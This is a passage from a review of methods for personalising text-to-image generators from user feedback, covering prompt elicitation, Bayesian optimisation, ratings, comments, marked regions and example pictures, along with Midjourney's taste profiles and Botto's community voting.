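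Wen and colleagues first tested the system with simulated users. On 29 professional design tasks, one measure of likeness to the target rose from 0.47 for the original prompts to 0.61. A language model that asked questions without the formula reached 0.60. Asking questions therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but the formula produced good pictures sooner.

They then gave 128 people a design task, such as a poster or a dream bedroom, and let them decide what they wanted. Half used the system and half wrote prompts by hand. The system's users rated the match with their intent 19.8% higher, at 21.8 against 18.2 on a scale from 4 to 28. They also needed fewer attempts, 4.9 against 8.1. But they answered between 10 and 11 questions each, and the questions also included pictures, so they didn't necessarily look at fewer images. They rated 53% of the questions as useful and reported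 about the same workload as the other group.

Some participants found preferences they hadn't known about. One said that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". Another began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals and pop art. Wen and colleagues see this as helping users form an intent, though their method assumes that users already have preferences to uncover. Such discoveries are hard to distinguish from suggestions. The second participant may have wanted pop art without knowing it, or only because it was one of the options.

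### Searching without words

All three systems turn the user's choices back into a prompt. MultiBO starts once prompting no longer helps. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. She can't describe what is wrong with the best picture so far, but she can tell when another one is closer.

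MultiBO uses preferential Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings from a small number of comparisons. The settings are numbers that shift, stretch, rotate and bend the network's internal features during the first fifth of the denoising steps. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how much a person will like each possible setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The model assumes that people like similar settings about equally, so when Alice picks a picture, its predictions for nearby settings rise and their uncertainty falls.

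The program then looks for a setting with a high expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[ max(f(x) − f\*, 0) ]

Here f(x) is Alice's unknown liking for the picture that setting x produces, f\* is her estimated liking for the best picture so far, and E averages over the model's uncertainty. A worse picture counts as zero because she can keep the old one. If f\* is 1.0, two candidates might compare like this:

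| Candidate | Predicted liking | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to her favourite | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Quite different | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 |

The program chooses the second candidate because, although it is probably slightly worse than Alice's favourite, it has a real chance of being much better. Once MultiBO has found the most promising setting this way, it makes four pictures from settings spread between that one and her current favourite, with some random variation. Alice picks one or more, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times.

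In the experiments, a person chose an existing picture as the target and guided the search towards it. Thirty outside volunteers then judged which methods came closest. MultiBO's win rate was 71%, compared with 32% for a version in which a program made the choices by measuring each picture's distance from the target. This is strong evidence that people notice kinds of likeness that such a program misses.

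Offering four pictures worked much better than offering two, and six was only slightly better than four. With ten, the final pictures were further from the target, which Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute to people choosing less reliably. They also found that the search can stall near the end, when the options are all about equally good or equally bad. The painter with forty similar harbours could have the same problem. Since MultiBO only rearranges what the generator was already making, it may never produce a lit window.

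### What simulated users can show

Simulated users cost little and let researchers test several methods under identical conditions. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a very simple simulated user that prefers whichever picture is more like an ideal, which is the picture produced by a prompt the researchers chose. For their first tests, Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, giving it a target picture or a written brief and having it answer the questions.

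Tests like these can show that a method finds a fixed target quickly, but not that people have such a target, because the researchers supply it. A simulated user also doesn't get tired or accept a disappointing picture to finish the session, unless programmed to.

PASTA's simulator supplied the rewards for training the value function, even in the version trained only on real raters' sessions. Nabati and colleagues also used it to score finished sessions, and they report that PASTA's scores rose in every round. Because PASTA was trained to raise these scores, the increase is expected and adds little to the raters' own verdicts.

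### Whether users got what they wanted

The tests with people used quite different measures of success:

| Test | Whose aim was it? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | The rater's, following a specific prompt | Ratings of each round, choices between final pictures |
| Hierarchical feedback, visible target | The researchers' | Rounds, likeness to the target |
| Hierarchical feedback, no target | The participant's | Rounds, reported effort and creative support |
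| Adaptive Prompt Elicitation | The participant's, within a set task | Reported match with intent, number of attempts |
| MultiBO | A person's choice of an existing picture | Likeness to the target |

Likeness is the easiest measure to check, but it requires a target that already exists as a picture. When people pursued their own ideas, the tests had to rely on what they reported and when they stopped. A person may stop after six rounds because she has found the picture she wanted, or because she doesn't expect the results to get any better.

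Some people seem to have settled for less than they wanted. Wang and colleagues tested their system without its three stages, and it succeeded only when users gave up some of the features they wanted. In Wen and colleagues' study, people chose "Other" for fewer than 5% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 never used it. The options may have suited them, but the researchers also suggest that typing an answer took more effort than clicking one. PASTA's raters had to pick a column in every round, even if they disliked all four.

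A delayed comparison would help show whether the painter found the picture they wanted or just settled for one. The painter could pursue the same harbour with two systems, then choose between the final pictures a week later without knowing which system made which. Half the participants should use the systems in the opposite order, because the first session might change what they want from the second. Participants could also reject both pictures, which would show how often neither system produced what they wanted.

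### What carries over to the next picture

Each session in these studies began with no record of the user's earlier sessions. PASTA's value function carries over what it learned from many people, but PASTA has to infer each user's preferences again. It could start from the user type it inferred last time, but with only about 16 types, that would be a rough guide to one artist's taste. MultiBO's settings would be hard to reuse, because the same shift or bend can have a different effect on another picture.

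Hierarchical feedback could save its odds ratios, and Adaptive Prompt Elicitation could save its list of requirements. The list would probably be more useful to an artist because she can edit it. Before starting a new picture, the painter could keep the rough brushwork and delete the cold light, which she wanted only for the harbour. But the list would omit any quality that the system's questions hadn't mentioned, even if she had chosen a picture for it.

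## Comparing ratings, choices, comments and marked regions

In most of the systems described so far, people gave feedback by clicking to rate a picture, pick one from a set, or mark one as good or bad. An artist could also rank her drafts, write comments, circle the part that is wrong, or supply pictures she already loves. Some of these kinds of feedback can carry much more information than a click, but they take more effort.

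### What one answer can carry

If a question has N possible answers and all are equally likely, one answer carries log₂ N bits. This gives an upper limit for each form of feedback:

| Answer | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two pictures | 2 | 1.0 |
| Best of four pictures | 4 | 2.0 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Best and worst of four pictures | 12 | 3.6 |
| Ranking of four pictures | 24 | 4.6 |
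| One square marked on a 16 by 16 grid | 256 | 8.0 |
| One of 500 visual qualities, named as liked or disliked | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Ranking of nine pictures | 362,880 | 18.5 |

The real amounts are lower because people are inconsistent and some answers are easy to guess. A ranking of nine pictures yields 36 pairs, as in ImageReward's data, but carries only 18.5 bits because many of those pairs follow from the others. A slider with 100 positions also provides less information than its number of positions implies, because small differences between ratings are mostly noise.

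More bits help only if they concern something the person cares about. The illustrator could score every draft for brightness, but those scores wouldn't help a learner predict which drafts she would call "dead".

### One overall score against twelve detailed ones

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether detailed feedback makes a better reward model. They used about 5,000 generated images. Nine people had rated each one from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a particular purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The team averaged these ratings into one score per image.

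One reward model learned to predict the overall score directly. Others worked in two stages. The first stage predicted up to 12 detailed scores, and the second combined them into an overall score:

R = w_0 + w_1·s_1 + w_2·s_2 + … + w_12·s_12

Each s is a detailed score and each w is a learned weight. Eight scores described the image, for instance whether it was distorted, photorealistic, chaotic or funny. The other four measured whether the image matched the actions, descriptions, objects and relations in the prompt.

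These detailed scores came from automated systems, not people. A model called PaLI answered questions about the image, and a separate question-answering system checked the image against the prompt. The study therefore tests how useful a detailed description is, but not how useful detailed feedback from a person would be.

The model trained directly on the overall score predicted people's ratings better than the detailed models and needed only one label per image. Adding the four prompt scores to the eight image scores improved the detailed models' predictions, but they were still worse than those of the overall-score model.

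The two-stage design helps explain this. If two harbour images get the same 12 scores, the formula must give them the same reward, even if everyone prefers one of them. A model that works directly from the image can reward them differently. Collins and colleagues also suggest that PaLI may apply "captivating" differently than people do, and that averaging ratings made for different purposes may have made the target less precise.

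The disadvantage disappeared in a second test, in which people compared the images each reward model scored highest from a generated set. They preferred the overall-score model's images 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the remaining 49.5%. People were usually even less sure about single qualities. They answered "unsure" 62.5% of the time when asked which image was more captivating, and 98.6% of the time when asked which was funnier.

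### When the details helped

Collins and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they knew what made an image good. They replaced human ratings with a decision tree, a fixed series of checks based on whether PaLI classified the image as photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. They trained several reward models to predict the tree's output.

A model that learned from those three qualities beat the one that learned only from the verdict. Adding the other five image qualities made little difference, and a model that learned from only those five did far worse.

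So detailed feedback can help a great deal when the questions cover the right qualities, but it can do harm when they don't. This is a serious problem for an artist, who may not know which qualities matter to her. The illustrator could answer all eight image questions about every draft without mentioning what makes one look dead, while her overall verdict would at least take it into account.

### How long the answers took

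Collins and colleagues had assumed that every label costs the same, but their annotators' times varied widely:

| Question about two images | Average time |
|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 52.7 seconds |
| Which is more distorted? | 56.1 seconds |
| Each of the other seven qualities | 12.8 to 24.1 seconds |

The eight detailed questions took 186 seconds in total, about 3.5 times as long as the overall question. That is less than half the time implied by the assumption that every question takes equally long, but the detailed answers still have to be as useful as three or four overall verdicts to justify the time they take.

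These times also suggest that six seconds per judgement, the figure used for estimates so far, is too low when people look carefully. At 52.7 seconds each, 200 choices would take almost three hours instead of 20 minutes. An artist comparing her own drafts may be faster, because she already knows what she asked for.

### A vocabulary from painters

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, worked with painting experts to list 246 pairs of good and bad attributes under seven headings, including composition, brushwork and light. A painting can have both good and bad attributes, which a single score or a choice between two paintings can't record. For example, a painting might have a clear circular composition, but the circle might be so closed that nothing breaks its shape.

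The experts supplied the vocabulary, and an AI agent used it to label 10,277 paintings. Training then had two stages. First, the team fine-tuned a copy of the generator on the paintings with their labels in the prompt, so that it learned what each label looks like. Then the copy made two noise estimates for each noisy painting. One led towards the painting's good attributes and away from its faults:

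z_w = (1 − ω) · ε_bad + ω · ε_good

Here ε_good and ε_bad are the copy's estimates when the prompt names the good attributes and the faults, respectively, and ω is greater than 1. If the two estimates for one pixel are 0.5 and 0.3, and ω is 2, the combined estimate is 0.7, which exaggerates the difference between them. The other estimate led towards a version that kept the faults. A variant of the Diffusion-DPO loss trained the final generator to follow the combined estimate and avoid the other one. After this training, the user doesn't have to name any of the attributes.

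Meng and colleagues compared three forms of feedback on the generator SDXL. The agent counted the faults in the resulting pictures:

| Feedback used in training | Faults per picture | HPS v2 score | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, averaged over the seven headings | 5.84 | 0.265 | 0.519 |
| A good-or-bad verdict under each heading | 5.27 | 0.292 | 0.930 |
| The full list of attributes | 5.18 | 0.304 | 0.931 |

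This result is closer to the second experiment by Collins and colleagues than to their first, which it seems to contradict. The agent that labelled the training paintings also counted the faults, so the training used the right attributes by design. The version trained on one score had the same number of faults as the SDXL baseline in the team's main comparison, so training on that score may have achieved very little. Most of the improvement came with seven simple verdicts, and the hundreds of finer labels added much less.

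Scores and written feedback may also have different effects. In *EmoFeedback²* (2025), which aims to generate pictures that convey a chosen emotion, scores put the emotion into the first version of a picture, while written feedback mainly enriched its details. An AI model supplied both, and the evidence for this difference comes from example pictures.

### Comments on a few pictures

A comment lets the person choose which qualities to mention. *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who likes cool colours and dislikes pixel art. If she sees pixel art in cool colours, she has to combine the two reactions into one like or dislike, unless she can write a comment that describes each separately.

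ViPer collects comments once and uses them for all later pictures:

1. The user picks some of about 50 pictures in varied styles and writes what she likes or dislikes about each. Salehi and colleagues say that eight descriptive comments can be enough.
2. A model that reads images and text turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked visual attributes, such as "rough brushstrokes" or "gloomy".
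3. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, E, turns the prompt and the two lists into numbers, and the program combines them.
4. The generator uses the result, along with a similar correction to its noise estimates, to make the picture. Its weights don't change.

The combination in the third step is:

p = E(prompt) + β · (E(liked) − E(disliked))

The user can set β with a slider. At 0 her taste has no effect, and at 1 it has the full effect.

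Few real comments came with a known list of the writer's tastes, so the team trained the second step on 5,000 simulated people. Each had about 50 liked and disliked attributes, and GPT-4 wrote comments to match those tastes, including occasional typos and sarcasm.

ViPer's tests used twenty people, who each commented on between 8 and 20 pictures. For up to 15 prompts, they then ranked eight pictures, only one of which ViPer had made for them. When the other seven were not personalised, participants ranked the picture made for them first 86.1% of the time. When the other seven were made for other participants, they did so 65.4% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

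The 65.4% figure is the better evidence of individual taste, because all eight pictures reflected someone's preferences. If the other seven are equally appealing, the formula in PASTA's simulator converts 65.4% to about 93% for a choice between two pictures. The comparable figure in the PAMELA viewer study was 54%.

That gap is probably inflated. Salehi and colleagues tried to limit the overlap between participants' preferences, which makes the right picture easier to find. A participant who has just written that she loves gloomy, muted scenes may also rank the picture that follows her comments first because she recognises it. Testing participants some weeks later would reduce this effect. Even so, a few minutes of writing produced a difference people could clearly see, which ratings of finished pictures have rarely done.

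### What the list of attributes leaves out

Salehi and colleagues compiled ViPer's list of about 500 attributes in 20 categories from the suggestions of several language models. The second step can add others, such as a colour the user mentions, but they accept that the list won't cover everything. Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads only 77 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so it can ignore part of a long list of attributes. The generator also can't apply an attribute it never learned to draw.

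Some of the loss happens earlier, when the model translates comments into attributes. If the illustrator calls a grey picture of a woman "dead", the model might add "muted colours" to her dislikes. ViPer would then steer all her pictures away from grey, even if she loves grey and was objecting to the woman's pose. She could also mislead the system by giving a plausible reason that isn't the real one. Her choices between pictures don't have this problem, since she doesn't have to explain them.

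Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that some people find their preferences hard to put into words. Ryu and colleagues avoid written profiles of taste because they consider them too sensitive to wording. Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, argue that methods like ViPer concentrate on surface qualities such as colour and style but miss preferences about content.

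### Showing where a picture fails

A rating or choice applies to a whole picture, so it doesn't show which part the person liked or disliked. An artist who likes the composition but not a mangled paw could mark the paw. RichHF-18K, a dataset built on 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images, records such marks, the prompt words that each image doesn't match, and several detailed scores.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, turn criticism into training pairs. Their method, RPO, works like this:

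1. An AI critic, LLaVA-Critic, describes how a picture fails to match its prompt.
2. A second model turns the critique into two or three short editing instructions, such as changing a red dog to yellow.
3. An image editor applies them while keeping most of the picture unchanged.
4. A reward model decides whether the original or the edited picture is better. By ImageReward's scores, the edited one wins about 60% of the time.
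5. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator on the resulting pairs.

The third step makes these pairs more informative than two separately generated pictures. If only the dog's colour has changed, the two pictures are mostly the same, so the training signal comes mainly from the dog.

The team also compared ways of telling GPT-4o what to edit, including RichHF's marked regions and written critiques. Instructions based on LLaVA-Critic's critiques led to much higher-scoring edits than those GPT-4o wrote without help, so the team chose written critiques. When GPT-4o first wrote its own critique, its instructions got worse. The test measures only how well GPT-4o uses each kind of feedback. An editing program that redraws just the marked area might make better use of the regions.

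### Whether the edited pairs beat plain ones

Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on several sets of pairs:

| Training pairs | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human choices | 20.66 | 0.2650 | 0.278 |
| 200,000 human choices | 20.74 | 0.2657 | 0.364 |
| 100,000 human choices and 100,000 edited pairs | 20.75 | 0.2663 | 0.440 |
| 100,000 human pairs with ImageReward picking the winners | 20.45 | 0.2645 | 0.391 |

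On PickScore and HPS v2, the edited pairs helped about as much as another 100,000 human choices, which is useful because they need no human labour. They did clearly better only on ImageReward, which also seems to have been used to pick the winners among the edited pairs, so a rise in its score is expected. This effect can be large. In the last row, relabelling the original 100,000 pairs with ImageReward gave a higher ImageReward score than 200,000 human choices.

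No person wrote the critiques. The results in the table come from reward models, whose scores can rise even when people like the images less. On SDXL, adding the edited pairs raised ImageReward from 0.918 to 0.935 but slightly lowered PickScore. The experiment also didn't test adding 100,000 AI-labelled pairs without critiques or edits, so it can't show how much the criticism itself contributed.

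The same steps could work with an artist as the critic. The illustrator might circle a limp hand and write "gripping the curtain". An editor would redraw the hand, and her choice between the two versions would provide a small, specific preference. But if the whole picture feels lifeless, she would have no particular region to circle.

### Learning from liked and disliked pictures

Example pictures avoid words altogether. They also contain far more detail than any comment, but the learner has to work out which details matter.

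Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start with a single picture the user likes. A model that reads images describes it in keywords for style, mood, theme and visual elements, which then expand the prompt and steer the generator. The user doesn't need to write comments, and can correct the result over several rounds. But the system has to treat everything in the picture as something the user likes. In one of the team's examples, the new picture takes both a black and grey colour scheme and some broken cars from the reference. The team presents this as a success, but a user who liked only the colours might not want the cars. Krea's style references are meant to leave out such subject matter.

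Mo and colleagues use several liked and disliked pictures, which helps to narrow down the reason. If the painter likes two cold harbours and dislikes a third, coldness is unlikely to be what separates them. Their predictor looks at eight labelled pictures and a new one, then estimates whether the person will like the new one. One part of its training loss is:

L₊ = −log σ( M₊(liked) − M₊(disliked) )

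M₊ is the model's "like" score for a picture, given the person's examples. The loss falls as the liked picture's score rises further above the disliked one's, and it has a matching term for a "dislike" score. The model also learns ten sets of numbers that all users share, and it uses them in similar ways for people with similar examples.

The team tested it on real choices by 70 Pick-a-Pic users:

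| Predictor | Example pictures | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | None | 50.0% |
| ViPer's predictor | 8 | 55.2% |
| PickScore, trained on the same data | None | 57.7% |
| Mo and colleagues' model | 8 | 61.7% |

The model given eight example pictures therefore scored about four points higher than a good model of average taste, although the two models also differ in size and design. ViPer's predictor did worse than PickScore, but it is a separate tool that judges pictures from examples and doesn't read comments, so its result is weak evidence about comments as feedback.

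Ten human experts also studied users' example pictures and predicted the users' choices in 200 cases. They were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. With so few cases, the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Both results suggest that a handful of examples is not enough to predict a user's choices reliably, even for experts.

For generating pictures, the team used 30 simulated users, each a language model with assigned likes and dislikes. Ten experts judged which pictures better matched the examples, and they chose this method's pictures at least 79% of the time against every alternative. The experts were judging the match with someone else's examples, so this doesn't show that anyone got a picture they personally wanted.

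### What PrefGen took from the examples

*PrefGen* trains the generator to respond directly to examples, and relies on simulated users on a much larger scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated 50,153 people, each with about 50 assigned attributes, who together labelled 990,998 images. These simulated people are probably much more consistent than real ones. Their taste also consists entirely of named attributes, so testing with them can't show whether the method would learn a preference that nobody can describe.

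A separate test used the histories of 38 real Pick-a-Pic users, with five pairs of liked and disliked pictures for each request. PrefGen's pictures scored 57.1 for similarity in style to what the user liked, compared with 54.5 for InstantStyle, which copies the style of a single picture. PrefGen also led by 76.8 to 69.4 on how likely the user was to like the result, but that measure comes from the team's own predictor, which also supplies part of the description that PrefGen generates from. Fifteen people with design experience, who were also judging the match with another person's examples, preferred PrefGen's pictures to each alternative at least 63% of the time.

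PrefGen describes a user in three parts: her general tastes, what separates her likes from her dislikes, and the visual details of one liked picture. The researchers swapped each part for another user's and measured how similar in style the results were to what the original user liked:

| Part swapped | Style similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| General tastes | 59.0 |
| What separates likes from dislikes | 58.3 |
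| The one liked picture | 53.3 |

Most of the style therefore came from one picture. In another test, leaving that picture out lowered the score to 37.5. This suggests that an artist should choose the picture she supplies carefully, and that much of what looks like learned taste here is closer to copying a style. Copying may be what she wants for a series of illustrations, but it is less useful if she wants the next picture to look unlike anything she has made before.

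### Comparisons at equal effort

None of these studies gave the same people the same amount of time with each form of feedback. Several comparisons are therefore still missing:

- Comments against likes, rankings and example pictures. Salehi and colleagues compared ViPer with a method for each, and the user preferred ViPer's pictures, but they show this for only one person. The methods also differed in how they changed the generator.
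- One overall score against several detailed scores, with people supplying both.
- Marked regions against choices, with an artist marking her own drafts.
- Full rankings against picking only the best and worst. The evidence that best-and-worst answers are steadier comes from a study of life values, not pictures.
- Ten minutes of choosing example pictures against ten minutes of choosing between drafts.

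The number of answers would differ greatly between forms of feedback. In 20 minutes, an artist might make 200 quick choices, or about 23 choices at the pace of the annotators in the study by Collins and colleagues. In the same time, the artist might write 20 comments at a minute each. The figures in the table below come from different people, pictures and generators, so they can't be used to rank the forms.

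| Form of feedback | Best evidence | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scores | PAMELA's predictor was right on 61.4% of disputed pairs for known raters | Sorting many finished pictures into broad grades | Small differences are mostly noise |
| Several detailed scores | Beat one score when they covered the right qualities, in a simulation by Collins and colleagues | Standards that people have already agreed on | Harmful if they miss the quality that matters |
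| Choices between two pictures | Personal weights added 5.5 to 7.9 points of accuracy for Pick-a-Pic users | Telling similar drafts apart | At most one bit each, and no reason |
| Rankings | ImageReward's team got 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | Ordering a small batch of drafts | Slow, and no reason |
| Written comments | 20 people put their own picture first 65.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance, in the test by Salehi and colleagues | General tastes that the artist can name | Misses or mistranslates what she can't name |
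| Marked regions and critiques | AI-written critiques were worth about as much as extra human choices on two of the reward models used by Zhao and colleagues | Local faults, such as a limp hand | Little use when the whole picture feels wrong |
| Example pictures | 61.7% accuracy for real users, against 57.7% for average taste, in the test by Mo and colleagues | A style the artist can point to | Doesn't show which part of the picture she likes |

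## Two systems in public use: Midjourney's taste profiles and Botto's votes

Two public systems have been learning from people's choices for years. Midjourney, a company that sells subscriptions to its image generators, lets each user build a profile of their taste. Botto is an art project that makes pictures from generated prompts and learns from its community's votes. The artist Mario Klingemann conceived it and launched it in October 2021.

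### Building a Midjourney profile

Midjourney introduced personalisation in June 2024. Users compared pictures in pairs on its website, then added the code "--p" to a prompt to apply their taste. The Decoder reported that the feature needed at least 200 ratings or likes.

Late that year, the company lowered the minimum to 40. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings but will still improve with 2,000. Users could now keep several profiles, so an illustrator could have one for children's books and another for horror covers.

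Version 7, released in April 2025, was the first to turn personalisation on by default, and users had to unlock a profile before they could try it. Unlocking one took 200 pairs, according to Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model*, and about five minutes, according to Midjourney's *V7 Alpha*. That is about 1.5 seconds per pair, a quarter of the six seconds assumed in earlier estimates, so the profile records mostly first impressions.

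To build a profile, Midjourney users now click the pictures they like in a scrolling list instead of comparing pairs. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* describes the list as faster and more accurate, and says it spares users the anxiety of one-on-one comparisons. But an unclicked picture is ambiguous, because the user may have disliked it or just scrolled past.

Before releasing version 8, Midjourney asked users to help calibrate its personalisation. In *V8 Rating Party*, it told them to expect pairs of pictures with strongly different aesthetics, made from random users' prompts, and to pick the one they personally found more beautiful. These choices can show someone's broad preferences, but they probably reveal much less about how the painter would choose among forty similar harbours.

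Version 8.2 followed in July 2026. Midjourney's *Version 8.2* says that personalisation will "understand" a user's taste much better, especially if she has given many ratings, and that new profiles draw on a larger and better pool of pictures, but it gives no figures. Midjourney's *Using the Website* says that version 7 profiles also work with 8.2.

More recent changes mostly concern editing images and browsing styles. Midjourney's *Alpha Changelog* (2026), from September, describes an early "Change Style" feature and an editor that takes plain instructions and up to four reference images. The editing model works with both profiles and moodboards, according to Midjourney's *Edit Model*. niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026) describes similar editing, added in November, for the anime generator that Midjourney develops with the company Spellbrush.

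### Setting the strength

A setting called "stylize" controls how strongly a profile affects a picture. It runs from 0 to 1,000, with a default of 100, according to Midjourney's *Personalization*. When Midjourney launched a test version of V8 in March 2026, it was still working on the default look and encouraged users to raise the setting to 1,000.

The painter who loves warm colours would want a low setting for her cold harbour. But one setting controls the whole profile, so lowering it would also weaken everything else the profile had learned, such as her liking for rough brushwork. She could instead build a separate profile from cold pictures.

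Each profile has a shareable code that changes when she adds ratings. Old codes keep producing the old style, so she can go back if later ratings make the pictures worse. niji・journey's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025) says that users can also blend profiles made for the same model.

### Moodboards

A profile depends on the pictures Midjourney offers for rating, but users choose the pictures for a moodboard themselves, by uploading them, linking to them or selecting from their earlier generations. Midjourney's *Moodboards* recommends moodboards for "when words just aren't enough". The stylize setting controls the strength of moodboards as well as profiles, and users can combine the two.

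A moodboard gives an artist a more direct way to show what she wants in one work. The painter could collect ten pictures of winter light, use them for the harbour and leave them out of her next prompt. But she can't add a near miss, such as a harbour with the right light and the wrong mood, and label it as something to avoid.

The company says that more diverse pictures lead the model to "remix them in more complex ways". So a varied board may give an artist unexpected combinations when she wants only the quality the pictures share. If she pairs a grey photograph of ice with a loose watercolour of a street because both feel empty, she may get a watercolour of ice.

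### What Midjourney has not shown

Midjourney hasn't disclosed how a profile changes a picture. It could train a LoRA for each user, as HERO does, or feed each user's vector to a shared generator, as PPD does. The company also hasn't published a blind comparison with the default style or any figures on how accurately a profile predicts its owner's future choices. It would be useful to know whether Midjourney does better than PAMELA, whose predictions for newcomers were only slightly better than chance on disputed pairs.

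Midjourney's anime partner, niji・journey, offers some informal evidence in *Introducing Personalization!* (2024). A developer describes generating pictures in several participants' personal styles, shuffling them together and asking people to pick their favourites. Many of the pictures looked dubious to the developer, but each participant picked the ones in their own style every time. This is encouraging, and mixing the pictures is a good design because it compares one person's style with another's. However, the post doesn't give the number of people or pictures.

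The same post includes an anecdote about an event where ten people were each supposed to make about 10,000 ratings. Three of the resulting styles were identical. The organiser then admitted that two people hadn't turned up and that he had completed the task three times himself. niji・journey concluded that a style built from 10,000 ratings is as unique as a fingerprint.

This is a useful accidental test of whether the same person gets the same profile twice. But 30,000 ratings take 12.5 hours even at 1.5 seconds each, so he may have rushed. Someone who always clicked the left-hand picture would also produce three matching profiles, because the ratings would contain no taste for the system to learn. The result also doesn't show how repeatable a profile is after 200 ratings.

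niji・journey advises people to skip a pair if they like neither picture, and says that 200 ratings of pictures they really like are worth more than 1,000 of pictures they don't. A system that learned only from the difference between two pictures could still use a choice between two bad ones. The advice therefore suggests that the anime system treats the chosen picture partly as an example to imitate.

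Rating varied subjects also helps, because someone who rates only pictures of women will get a style that renders men badly. niji・journey's developer noticed that cats in pyjamas looked different in cat lovers' styles than in other people's. An illustrator's profile that works well for portraits may therefore have little effect on pictures of harbours.

An outside assessment, *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, calls the feature inefficient, noisy and crude, but useful enough to recommend. It suggests active learning, which means choosing the pictures whose ratings would be most informative.

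Because profile codes can be shared, users could run a test like the two-artist trial suggested for HERO. For each of 40 prompts, two friends could make one picture with each friend's code, at the same strength, and have someone else hide which picture came from which code. If each friend picked the picture from her own profile at least 27 times, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since one person guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time.

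### How Botto turns votes into pictures

Botto's community is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that makes decisions through votes tied to a cryptocurrency. Holders of its token, $BOTTO, can vote on pictures. Botto's documentation and a 2022 paper by Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, in *Botto*, describe a weekly cycle:

1. A program combines random words and phrases into prompts.
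2. Several image generators turn the prompts into as many as 70,000 pictures a week.
3. A taste model, which works like a reward model trained on the community's votes, selects 350 of them.
4. The 350 pictures join a pool of 1,050. Voters see two pictures at a time and pick one.
5. The winner goes to auction, and the 349 lowest-scoring pictures leave the pool to make room for the next 350.
6. The votes train both the prompt program and the taste model. Features of prompts that produced popular pictures become more likely to appear again.

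The votes don't change the generators' weights. Botto's team avoids extra fine-tuning so that the generators can produce as many styles as possible. In effect, Botto combines prompt optimisation with selection from a very large number of drafts.

The project lets people guide it only by voting, so nobody can edit a picture or write a prompt for one. However, its prompt program started with a few prompts that people had chosen, along with random ones.

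### What voters never see

In a week when Botto makes 70,000 pictures, its taste model rejects 199 of every 200. By January 2025, Botto had made more than 4 million pictures that no voter had seen. If the taste model is wrong about a kind of picture, it may keep that kind from the voters who could correct it.

Suppose voters have so far chosen foggy landscapes in 60% of their comparisons. The taste model predicts 50% for collages, which voters have hardly seen but would actually choose 70% of the time. If the program always shows the 350 pictures with the highest predictions, it shows only landscapes. The votes confirm that people like landscapes, and the estimate for collages stays at 50%.

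Now suppose the program reserves 35 of the 350 places for collages. Even with one vote on each, the result would usually fall between 62% and 78%. These votes would correct the taste model's underrating of collages, but the program would have to show some pictures that the model predicted would be less popular.

Botto similarly selects some prompt features and pictures that differ from what voters have seen before, so that it doesn't settle into a niche too quickly. The team doesn't say how many of the 350 places go to such pictures. The taste model is also meant to select pictures with a range of predicted popularity, which helps the program learn what people reject as well as what they like.

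Krea's variety reward also protects against sameness, but only by making pictures in a group differ from each other. Botto's unfamiliar pictures have to differ from pictures its voters have already judged, which gives voters a chance to correct the taste model.

Another part of Botto's design can still narrow the range. Each generator's share of the new pictures changes in proportion to the votes its pictures received. Suppose two generators start with half the places each, and one attracts 20% more votes per picture. If the pool contained only new pictures, its share would grow like this:

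| Weeks | More popular generator | Less popular generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% |
| 17 | 96% | 4% |

The more popular generator gets more places in the pool, which bring it more votes and then more places. Botto drops a generator whose share stays below 5%, although the community can bring it back. A fairly slight preference could therefore remove a generator that many voters liked. Counting votes per picture would remove the advantage of simply having more pictures in the pool.

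Midjourney has a milder version of this problem. Midjourney says its "For You" page shows pictures based mostly on the user's main profile. On niji・journey's mobile app, likes while browsing affect the main profile "very, VERY slightly". If Midjourney's own profiles still count likes, as they did at first, the page could gradually reinforce what the profile already contains. Rating randomly chosen pictures is less efficient but avoids this bias.

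### How Botto has changed

In 2022, Botto made about 4,000 pictures a week and showed voters 350, or about one in 11. It now makes 70,000 a week and shows them one in 200, so the taste model has far more influence over what voters see.

Botto's generators also changed, from VQGAN+CLIP and Stable Diffusion in 2022 to a set that later included Kandinsky, FLUX and newer versions of Stable Diffusion. Since January 2025, Botto has also made some pictures by combining an earlier picture with a random prompt. These "remixes" build on styles Botto has already produced, which could make its output more consistent but also narrower. In July 2025, the project added a second process called creative reasoning, which it says brings more intentional development.

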